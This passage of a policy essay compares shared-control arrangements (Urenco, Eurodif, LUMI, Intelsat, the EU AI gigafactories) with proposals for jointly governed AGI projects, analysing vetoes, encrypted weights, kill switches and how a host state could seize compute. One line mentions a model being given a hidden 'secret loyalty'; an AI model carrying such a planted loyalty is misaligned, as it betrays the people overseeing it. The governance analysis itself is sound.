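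| LUMI | EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states | Each funder, for its own share of computing time | Finland |
| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Consortia led by industry | The consortia; public buyers control only the time they buy | The host states |

### Urenco: three governments with one vote each

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the percentage by spinning uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 separates from the rest. An enrichment plant links thousands of centrifuges. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, just as the same computing cluster can train a weather model or a dangerous AI.

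In March 1969 British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed to form a joint uranium enrichment company, Urenco. Each country was to build a pilot plant, but Germany's was built at Almelo in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to WISE, an organisation that opposes nuclear power. Germany therefore had a share and a vote in Urenco but no plant on its own territory until Gronau opened in 1985.

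The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), entitles each country to an equal stake. Britain and the Netherlands still own a third each, and the energy companies RWE and E.ON split the German third. The governments supervise the joint companies through a separate Joint Committee, where each has one representative and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee decides where major plants go, whether the ownership of the companies may change, and whether technology or equipment may leave the three countries. The companies must carry out its directives.

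These vetoes cover the technology and its spread, but not daily business. The Dutch government has told its parliament that, as a shareholder, it has no insight into the contracts Urenco signs. A government that owned a third of an AI cluster on the same terms wouldn't know which models the customers were training.

A refusal at Urenco is also less disruptive than one under the flexHEG rules, where an expired version can lock every chip. Urenco's centrifuges can keep running without a renewed licence from the Joint Committee, so a veto can block a new plant or an export but doesn't halt existing work. No member could have left the treaty before July 1982, because it took effect in July 1971 and required members to wait ten years and then give a year's notice. After a withdrawal, the rules on secrecy, inspections and weapons continue until the partners agree on replacements.

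Urenco now has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany, and Eunice in New Mexico. Each host can stop the plant on its own soil without the Joint Committee. For example, Gronau's expansion depended on a licence that the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia granted in 2005, according to World Nuclear News' *German uranium oxide storage facility commissioned* (2026). But if a host closed or took over its plant, Urenco would still have the other three.

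### Centrifuges that the buyer can't open

Building the American plant required a further agreement, the 1992 Treaty of Washington, because it put secret technology outside the three countries. In 2005 the Treaty of Cardiff allowed France to join in making centrifuges, but did not admit it to Urenco itself. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which now makes centrifuges for both.

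ETC supplies centrifuges to Orano's plant in southern France on what the industry calls a black-box basis. ETC's staff assemble and install the machines. The plant's operators control the gas that goes in and comes out but don't learn how to build the centrifuges, so the host still needs ETC if it wants to expand the plant.

A sealed centrifuge doesn't limit how highly the operator enriches uranium, however, because that depends on how the operator connects the machines and how many times the gas passes through them. At the French plant, a treaty forbids making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and compliance depends on France and its inspectors rather than on the seal.

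Buyers of AI chips are already in much the same position. A company that owns 100,000 of Nvidia's chips can't manufacture another one, but it can run any program on them. Sealed supply on Urenco's model would therefore keep chip-making limited to a few manufacturers without sharing control of the chips in use. To share that control, the sealed unit would also have to check permissions, as flexHEG devices and off-switches would.

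### What A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands

The Joint Committee's veto over exports didn't stop a subcontractor's employee from taking centrifuge designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam from 1972 for a company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he helped translate secret German centrifuge documents into Dutch at Almelo. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used centrifuges based on those designs to enrich uranium for its nuclear weapons. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

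Cooperation had widened access to the secrets. German documents had to be translated for engineers in another country, and each partner depended on the security of the others' contractors. A jointly owned AI laboratory would face the same problem if each member state brought in its own staff and suppliers.

Khan's theft still left Pakistan with years of work. Its engineers had to buy special steel, motors and valves abroad and then learn to run thousands of fragile machines together. Someone who stole a finished model's weights could skip almost all of this.

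### Britain's request in 2026

In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help produce fuel for military reactors. Britain's submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, which the country has depended on the United States to supply since 1962. The request is the clearest recent test of what Urenco's partners can refuse.

The member governments can refuse less than the unanimity rule suggests. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the Treaty of Almelo bars the joint companies from making weapons-grade uranium for weapons, but not for submarine fuel. Britain could also build a separate military plant, because the treaty prohibits members only from *commercial* enrichment outside the partnership. The Joint Committee can veto exports from the three countries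 but has no explicit power to deny centrifuges to one of them.

The Netherlands, Germany or France could also object by instructing its representatives in ETC's corporate structure to vote against supplying the machines. The public might learn little about such a decision, since it would formally be an internal company matter.

The Dutch government seems unlikely to use this power. It told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, 2026) that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was obliged to help. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had documented this reservation at the time. Germany had made no public statement by July, and France has little reason to object, because its own plant enriches uranium for naval reactors. The panel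 expects the project to proceed.

Britain did not break the agreement, because the founders had given each other vetoes over a defined list of actions, and a member's military use at home was not on it. An AI agreement could leave the same gap if it required unanimous consent for commercial training runs but let each member exempt its national defence work. That exemption would cover the case Davidson and colleagues worried about, in which a head of government controls powerful AI systems.

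### Eurodif: a tenth of a plant in France

The partners in Eurodif, which dates from 1973, jointly funded a single plant at Tricastin in southern France. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes an early report that gives Belgium and Spain 11% each, Italy 25%, France 28%, and a company called Sofidif 25%. France owned 60% of Sofidif and Iran 40%, so Iran indirectly held 10% of Eurodif, and France held 43% in total.

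In 1974 the shah lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the Eurodif plant, a loan that would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. It was also due to take a direct 20% stake in Coredif, a sister company set up to study a second plant, which the partners never built.

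Only France had access to Eurodif's enrichment technology, and only French law governed the plant's operation. The Arms Control Association sees this as an advantage, because partners who never handle the technology have little opportunity to steal it. But the other partners also lacked the information to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment. Urenco's partners could cast informed votes, but this required sharing secrets, which Khan then stole.

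The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. The first dispute began when Iran's new government cancelled its agreement and stopped paying for uranium, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders.

The French side held the money and could sue in its home courts. Eurodif and Sofidif sought damages and asked French judges to freeze the repayments due to Iran, which led to *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* in 1982. Later in the litigation, in *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, France's highest civil court ruled in 1984 that a foreign state's immunity need not protect funds tied to the commercial deal in dispute.

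Iran's leverage came partly from outside the company. In October 1986, when negotiators initialled an agreement on the Iranian loan, French officials hoped Iran would help free French hostages held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*. France repaid $330 million, and in May 1987 Iran's parliament approved international arbitration for the dispute, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). Two years later, the governments were still holding monthly talks.

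Iran and France settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses. US consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so the money Iran got back was worth much less in real terms than the money it had lent.

By then Iran wanted nuclear fuel again and asked for uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. Iran kept its shares, but the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) explained that under the 1991 agreements the shares gave Iran no right to uranium or access to technology. Sofidif still took part in Eurodif's supervisory board, but France's 60% stake in Sofidif outweighed Iran's 40%. In 2007 France also blocked Iran's dividends to comply with UN sanctions.

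Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran. France was only partly responsible, because Iran cancelled first and later came under sanctions over its nuclear programme. But when Iran changed its mind, its 10% stake in the company gave it no way to make France deliver. Iranian officials have since cited the episode as proof that their country must enrich its own uranium, which it did with centrifuges derived from the designs that Khan stole from Urenco.

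A member of a shared AI cluster could likewise lose access after a change of government, which would give it a strong reason to build its own cluster outside the common rules.

### LUMI: one machine, divided by time

LUMI is a supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, with more than 550 petaflops of computing power. Its budget was over €202 million. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, paid half and owns the machine. A consortium of Finland, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland paid the rest, and the Netherlands joined later.

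LUMI's funders divide the computing time in proportion to what they invested. As Lappalainen explains in *LUMI for Business*, EuroHPC awards its half by peer review to researchers from across Europe, while each consortium country allocates its share under its own policies. Industry can use up to 20% of the total, according to the University of Tartu's *Project info*.

This division gives every partner access but no veto over the others. Under LUMI's allocation rules, a Danish project would not need Poland's approval. In effect, each partner owns a slice of the machine that it can use alone. This works well for science, where nobody minds which astronomers or chemists use the other slices. It doesn't prevent unilateral use, which would become dangerous once a single slice was large enough for a frontier-scale run.

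The people who can physically stop or redirect LUMI work for CSC, the non-profit company that houses it in its data centre. According to CSC, the Finnish state owns 70% of the company and Finnish higher education institutions own the rest. Under EU law CSC is the hosting entity, which the Council of the European Union (2021) defines as one with facilities to host and operate the supercomputer. CSC's staff could change the job queue, close an account or cut the power. EuroHPC, the legal owner, could object, go to court or refuse to fund the next machine, but none of these would restart a job that CSC had stopped.

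Finland could also use its control of the site to take the other countries' computing time. LUMI has roughly 12,000 AMD accelerators, each capable of about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about two months. Finland has had no evident reason to try this, and its partners are friendly states with many other ties to it. LUMI therefore shows that eleven countries can share a computer smoothly, but not how the arrangement would hold up between rivals.

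### LUMI's successor

On 31 August 2026 EuroHPC signed a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI, which will also be in Kajaani. EuroHPC expects it to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity and to open to users in 2027 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). EuroHPC will again pay half and own the machine. Six of LUMI's eleven countries (Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland) will pay the other half, and the remaining five are not taking part.

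Norway's contribution to LUMI-AI shows why a small country might prefer a share in a supercomputer to a machine of its own. For €20.4 million, Norway will get more computing power than its strongest national supercomputer provides, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). That is about 5% of LUMI-AI's price. If computing time were allocated in exact proportion to funding, Norway could use the equivalent of the whole machine for 19 days a year.

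Bull, which is building LUMI-AI, has belonged to the French state since March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. The six partners will depend on Bull for maintenance and on AMD, an American company, for accelerators, although neither France nor the United States is in the consortium. These suppliers can't decide what LUMI-AI is used for, but they could make the machine harder to repair or replace.

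EuroHPC's ownership may also be temporary. According to EU Reporter, rules that EU negotiators agreed in 2024 allow ownership of an AI supercomputer to transfer to the hosting entity five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. The host would then both house and own the machine, though by that time the hardware would be far behind the frontier.

### Governments as customers of the AI gigafactories

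The EU's next plan is much larger and gives governments a weaker position. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) created the legal basis in January 2026, and in July EuroHPC invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000. One of the larger sites could support a training run at least as large as Grok 4's.

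Industry-led consortia would build and operate the sites. The EU and member states would be anchor customers, promising in advance to buy computing time to reduce the risk for private investors. The EU's purchase would be worth up to 17% of a site's capital cost, according to a Council of the European Union document. Governments would decide who uses the time they bought, but the purchase would not let them veto jobs the operator ran for other customers. They would keep their ordinary legal powers over sites on their territory.

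Much of the money is still uncertain. The headline investment is €30 billion, but Open Future counts only about €1 billion as a firm EU commitment, which member states should match. Bidding for one of the call's two lots closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC extended the deadline for the other to 4 February 2027 to give governments time to approve their contributions (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, EuroHPC JU, 2026). In July, EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites running within 18 months.

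The EU promotes the gigafactories as a source of technological independence, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, points out that the chips remain American. The rules allow a gigafactory to have sites in several countries. Each host could stop a training run that needed all the sites at once, but if any one site were large enough to handle the run alone, its host or operator could proceed without the others.

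### Copyable output and machines that age quickly

Enriched uranium leaves a plant in cylinders that inspectors can weigh and seal. A reactor uses it up, so a supplier still has leverage because it can refuse the next delivery. Model weights are a file, so a partner who has taken a copy needs no further deliveries, and neither inspectors nor the other partners can be sure how many copies exist.

A cluster is also easier to divert than an enrichment plant. Moving from reactor fuel to weapons-grade uranium usually means reconnecting centrifuges or passing the uranium through them again, which gives inspectors some chance to notice. A cluster can switch from an approved job to a forbidden one in minutes, with no change to the building. A treaty for AI would therefore need checks inside the machines, or at least on their cables, whereas Urenco's treaty can rely more on measuring the material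 that goes in and out.

Centrifuges often run for more than 20 years, but LUMI has a planned life of seven, from 2021 to 2027. That is shorter than the eleven years a founder of Urenco had to wait before leaving, and shorter than the Eurodif dispute, which lasted about twelve years after the Iranian revolution. A partner locked out of a cluster could win its case in court but recover a machine too old to be useful. Treaties for AI clusters would need much faster ways to settle disputes, or a rule that lets a wronged partner keep its access while the case continues.

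The rapid ageing of chips gives suppliers more power, because a host that broke its agreement and lost its supply of new ones would fall behind the frontier within a few years. That threat might deter a host with long-term plans, but it would do little to deter one that needed the cluster for only a few months. Each new machine also requires a new agreement, so the other partners can exclude a member from the next machine without expelling it.

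Giving every partner a copy of each finished model could solve the problem Iran had at Eurodif, because the host could no longer shut a partner out by refusing delivery. But any partner with enough chips could then run the model without the others' consent. Encrypting the weights under a shared key would prevent this, provided that every partner could block the model's use and the host could not cut any partner off from it. No existing joint venture has combined those two protections.

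## Intelsat for AGI: a joint project with data centres in several countries

A joint venture could try to protect its members from the host, and from each other, by giving them the keys to the model and some of the machines that run it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches such a venture. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but the plan is easier to test than most proposals on this scale because it gives exact shares, votes and limits. The plan draws heavily on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites.

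### How the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States had the best communications satellites and could have built a global network alone. Congress instead created COMSAT, a private company, to build one with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons for this choice. The government wanted a quick victory in the space race and more influence in developing countries. It feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. It also needed other governments to agree on radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their soil.

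Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements with the United States in August 1964, two years after the law that created COMSAT. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, and under the rules its share could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined.

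That majority was not enough for fourteen kinds of important decision, which also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European votes were essential. For certain decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if 60 days passed without agreement. If the other three sided with the United States, Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

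The allies accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. Definitive agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables. The end of the Cold War also removed much of America's reason to support it, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

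Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give its allies a real say in a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that the allies could restrain that country in a crisis. No member's police could reach the satellites in orbit, whereas a data centre is always within reach of some country's police. Armed forces also built separate satellites for their own secrets, so Intelsat never had to govern the most sensitive uses. A joint AGI project might have to, because the same model could serve both a hospital and an army.

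### Nine founders and a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP

The AGI project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Although Taiwan dominates chip-making, Forethought leaves it out of the founding group so that China might find it easier to join later. Other governments and very large companies could buy shares as non-founding members.

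The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs.

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, unless the project approved the run and could verify that the model was not learning to automate AI research to any important degree. The limit is about twice Grok 4's training run, and the project could change it as algorithms improved. Countries that respected the limit and did not attack members would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would exclude all other countries from AI-related trade.

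The project would hire one or more AI companies and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Forethought wants it to have at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could pause for months at a dangerous moment without a rival overtaking it. A monopoly makes the internal controls more important, because if one member took control of the project, no other country would have a comparable model to defend itself with.

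In return for sharing, the United States would get help paying for the project. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the other eight would contribute $150 billion to a project of that size. Some of them could also put pressure on the United States. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the chip-making machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

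### What 52% of the votes can decide

Votes would follow ownership, and the other members could never have more than 48% of them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, limiting what values the developers may give it, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty. The United States could block any major decision, including one to enforce the treaty against itself.

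The United States would usually need votes from others to pass a major decision. If all shares carried votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15, which would bring the nine to 67%, a third of a point more than required. If the eight had equal shares of about 1.9% each, a single refusal would force the United States to find votes outside the founding group.

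However, companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought all of the last 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. It could also do so at the start, before the project had sold any of those shares. Governments other than the founders would have to buy more than one of the 23 points to prevent this.

The main text of the proposal guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this test out and requires only two thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but without the test the United States might not need the support of any other founder, rather than needing five. Since amending the treaty is itself a major decision, the United States could in that case rewrite any rule that protected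 its partners.

| Action | Requirement | Could the US do it alone? | Could the others do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | Majority of votes | Yes | No |
| Major decision, main text | Two thirds of votes and six founders | No | No |
| Major decision, draft treaty | Two thirds of votes | Only if other governments hold almost none of the last 23% | No |
| Unlocking the weights | Six founders | No | Yes |

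The list of major decisions doesn't include hiring security staff or maintaining the equipment that is supposed to restrain the host, so the United States could presumably settle both by simple majority. Smaller founders might not even have a seat on the board, which would be limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand's share would be far below 1%.

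### Six keys of nine

Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, if this proves technically feasible, so that unlocking them requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The Five Eyes countries would need one more founder to agree. Any four founders could keep the model locked, including the four outside the Five Eyes (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). The United States could not unlock the weights alone, or stop six of the other eight founders from unlocking them.

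These numbers assume that the founders split a key. Splitting the model itself into nine slices would instead give every founder a veto.

Deploying a model is a major decision, so the United States could veto it in a vote. But six other founders could still break the treaty by decrypting the weights without an American key and running the model in their own countries. Forethought designed the lock to guard against American defection, and the design leaves the United States with this risk.

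An American government might therefore demand that every decryption require its own key. This would make the decryption rule match the voting rule, but it would also let the United States cut its partners off, as France did to Iran at Eurodif. Without an American veto, six partners whom the United States had shut out could carry on with their own machines and a copy of the encrypted file. A founder can't have a veto over the others without risking one against itself, so the negotiators would have to decide whether they worried more about one member cutting off the rest or about the rest carrying on without it.

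### A switch for every founder

The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. The switches are meant for use if the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI. The proposal doesn't settle whether one leader could use a switch alone.

If any one of the nine founders could trigger the shutdown switch alone, a mistake or quarrel in a single capital might stop the project. Suppose each founder has an independent 2% chance per year of triggering the switch wrongly, because of a hacker, a false alarm or blackmail. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is about 17% a year. If six founders had to act together, wrongful shutdowns would be much rarer. But only eight founders would be left to respond to an American seizure, and any three of them could block the response by refusing.

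The switch would also have to work inside a building that the host country's soldiers might control, and they could cut the cable that carried a stop signal. Petrie's off-switches don't need a stop signal, but Forethought's plan doesn't include a hardware design.

Forethought also mentions a variant that the United States might find easier to accept, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If every founder kept its chips at home, the allies could destroy their half of the project, but the American half would remain intact. The variant therefore restrains the United States only if the allies own some of the chips on American soil.

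### What a host gains by seizing its share

Half of the project's compute would be in the United States. The draft treaty allows the other half to be in a single founding country or in several.

The table shows how long a host would take to complete a training run that the whole project could finish in six months, if the host seized the chips on its territory along with the code and data. The last column assumes that the host's capacity doubles every nine months and that it can add new chips during the run. The nine-month figure is Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate of the doubling time for the computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024.

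| Share of the chips seized | With no new chips | If capacity doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the United States) | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| 25% | 2 years | 14 months |
| 6.25% (one of eight equal shares) | 8 years | 2.3 years |

If the United States could keep adding chips at this pace, it would lose only two and a half months. The allies could lengthen the delay by refusing to sell it equipment. But the United States might not need new chips, because American cloud companies already own a large part of the world's AI compute. The treaty would forbid those companies from training frontier models outside the project, but it would leave their machines in place.

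Dividing the other half equally among eight countries would make each a much weaker threat, and none could quickly complete a frontier training run alone. This asymmetry is awkward for a plan meant mainly to restrain the United States.

A training run that needed every site at once would give each host country a veto, but engineers have good reason to avoid this design because links between distant sites are slow.

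Once a model is finished, the location of the chips gives even less protection. If the whole project could run a million copies of an AGI model, half the chips could run 500,000, which might be enough for a government that wanted to replace its officials and soldiers. Nearly all the protection would then have to come from encrypting the weights. Without encryption, splitting the sites mostly just delays unilateral use.

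### A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have divided custody of a data centre, though not under Forethought's rules, which no data centre follows. In May 2025 their presidents attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would have nearly five times the capacity of the site at New Carlisle. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would be able to use its computing power.

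Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

The first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so 200 megawatts could power roughly 200,000 H100s. Working together at 40% utilisation, these could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. If the UAE's government seized the site, the first stage alone might therefore give it enough hardware for a frontier-scale run. It would still need code, data and people who knew how to use them.

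The American government's influence comes mainly from its control over the supply of chips, and in July 2026 it relaxed its export rules for the United Arab Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE's government agencies and a list of approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American companies on the list, and G42 and Core42 as the Emirati ones. Those two must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

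Before the change, exports to G42 needed licences, which were contentious. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate within the administration. Washington could still take a company off the list, and it made the July rule without public consultation, so it could probably reverse the rule just as quickly. But either step would stop only new deliveries, and the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working.

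The rule also shows the risk of leaving export decisions to one government. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump, and pointed to reported concerns that American technology could reach China. If several governments had needed to approve the exports, private interests within one of them would have mattered less.

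Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first phase of the campus as a potential target. People familiar with the project told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread over several sites in the UAE, with air defences and some buildings underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

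Dispersal of this kind protects a project against missiles but doesn't share control, because one government would still police every site. Spreading the AGI project over nine countries would, to some extent, both protect it and share control. It would also put some sites closer to hostile neighbours, since South Korea is one of the founders.

The Abu Dhabi arrangement gives each government leverage over the other at one location, because the UAE holds the site and the United States controls supplies. It gives the UAE no say over a training run in Indiana, and it doesn't require both governments to approve a run in Abu Dhabi. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal would have much more power over one another, but only if the keys and switches worked.

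### Leaks, delay and exclusion

More members mean more people who could steal the project's secrets, as Khan did at Urenco, though membership might remove some countries' reason to spy. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, which would be reckless for AGI. The project could share much less, for example by giving founders pieces of the encrypted weights but not the training methods. However, founders who can't examine those methods can't easily tell whether somebody has planted a secret loyalty in the model.

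A project with nine governments might also be slow, and Forethought worries that bureaucracy could let competitors overtake it. Intelsat moved fairly fast, and the global satellite system was achieved in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy first publicly committed to one. The United States negotiated with only a few allies, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and everyone left the hardest disputes for the definitive agreements.

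Even so, the two years it took to reach the interim agreements would be a long time in AI. Sales of computing power would grow more than sixfold in two years if they kept doubling every nine months. Once the project existed, the American majority would speed up ordinary decisions, but only because the other partners could not delay them.

Most of the world's people live outside the nine founding countries. Forethought concedes that leaving them out of the founding group is unjust, but doubts that the United States would accept a broader group or that a project led by the United Nations could avoid stalemate. The 10% of the project set aside for countries in good standing would not change the balance much. India, with about 18% of the world's population, would get roughly 0.9%, half as much as the average founder other than the United States.

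China would have to enter as a junior member or stay outside. The threat of exclusion from AI trade might persuade it to respect the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, or might equally persuade it to build a rival project, which the founders could not control with their keys and switches. The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat in 1971 that remained small, but this is weak evidence that a Chinese rival would too, because China has a large AI industry.

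American dominance of the project is harder to defend. Forethought replies that the most likely alternative is an American project in which other countries have no vote, and that a limited check is better than none. As with Intelsat, the first agreement would be temporary. The members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

This promise is weaker for AGI than it was for Intelsat. When the United States signed the Intelsat agreements, all sides expected its technological lead to shrink, so its allies could expect to gain bargaining power. A country that dominated the first AGI project might instead see its lead grow. After five years with AGI, it might have no reason to give up votes in a new agreement, and its partners might be unable to force it to. It would be safer for the first treaty to set a fixed date for reducing that country's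 votes and a fixed cap on them, and to forbid amending that clause without the founders' consent.

### One guarded site

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed putting all advanced AI development in one place. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Governments would require cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would control exports of AI chips to countries that refused to take part. Vetted researchers would work in a heavily guarded facility with no internet connection. They would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move to stronger ones only after proving the earlier models safe.

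Any country could join, and all members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. This partly answers the complaint about exclusion. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that broad membership conflicts with security, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. Their proposal does not cover the politics of achieving a ban.

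A single site makes unilateral use easier, because a host that seized it would get all of the project's chips at once and could carry out its next run without delay. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral and secure location, but a small neutral country would struggle to keep out a great power, and a great power would not be neutral. The proposal also doesn't say how members would vote or who would hold the keys. Without such rules, MAGIC's director, or whoever could give the director orders, would control the only frontier laboratory in the world.

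Hausenloy and colleagues mention a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. They suggest it mainly to encourage a wider range of safety research, and warn that it would make security and control harder. The network would also bring MAGIC closer to Forethought's design, since no single host would have the whole project.

### Shareholders instead of a treaty

Under open global investment, one or more companies, probably in the United States, would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide, without a new international body. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Supporters argue that property law is older and sturdier than any treaty written for AGI, and that wealthy shareholders at home and abroad would resist a seizure because they would lose money. The model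 would also be quicker to adopt than a nine-nation project because the AI industry already works roughly this way.

A joint project would spread ownership more widely than a purely American one, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. But rich people and countries could buy far more shares than poor ones, and owning shares would not necessarily bring control. One version of the plan would issue shares with different numbers of votes, such as one, ten or a thousand each. If a company had 90 shares with one vote, nine with ten and one with a thousand, the holder of the last share would have 1,000 of the 1,180 votes, or about 85%.

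Shareholders normally elect directors and do not approve individual training runs, even when they have equal votes. They would struggle to notice a chief executive who secretly used the company's model to seek power. They would have more influence over a government that openly threatened the company, if that government still cared about investors and courts. But Iran kept its shares in Eurodif and still never got any uranium.

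The plan would put some of the company's data centres abroad so that, if the host government seized the company, other governments could seize the machines on their own territory. The host would still have whatever chips and unencrypted weights were within its borders. The plan also raises the possibility of a lock that several parties could use together to disable the most important hardware. Without such a lock, foreign shareholders would depend on the courts of the state they were trying to restrain.

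## Whether shared control survives a state that wants to seize it

A state that wants sole control of a shared project can usually try legal means before force. In 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency law against Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and China retaliated within days. Nexperia makes simple components rather than AI chips, but each government controlled a part of the company that the rest depended on. Designers of shared compute want to create roughly this arrangement deliberately.

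### Nexperia and the plant in Dongguan

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, sells billions of diodes, transistors and other basic chips, many of them to carmakers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought control of it in 2019. Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester make silicon wafers covered in circuits, which plants in Asia cut into chips and package. About 70% of the finished chips came from China, mostly from a plant in Dongguan.

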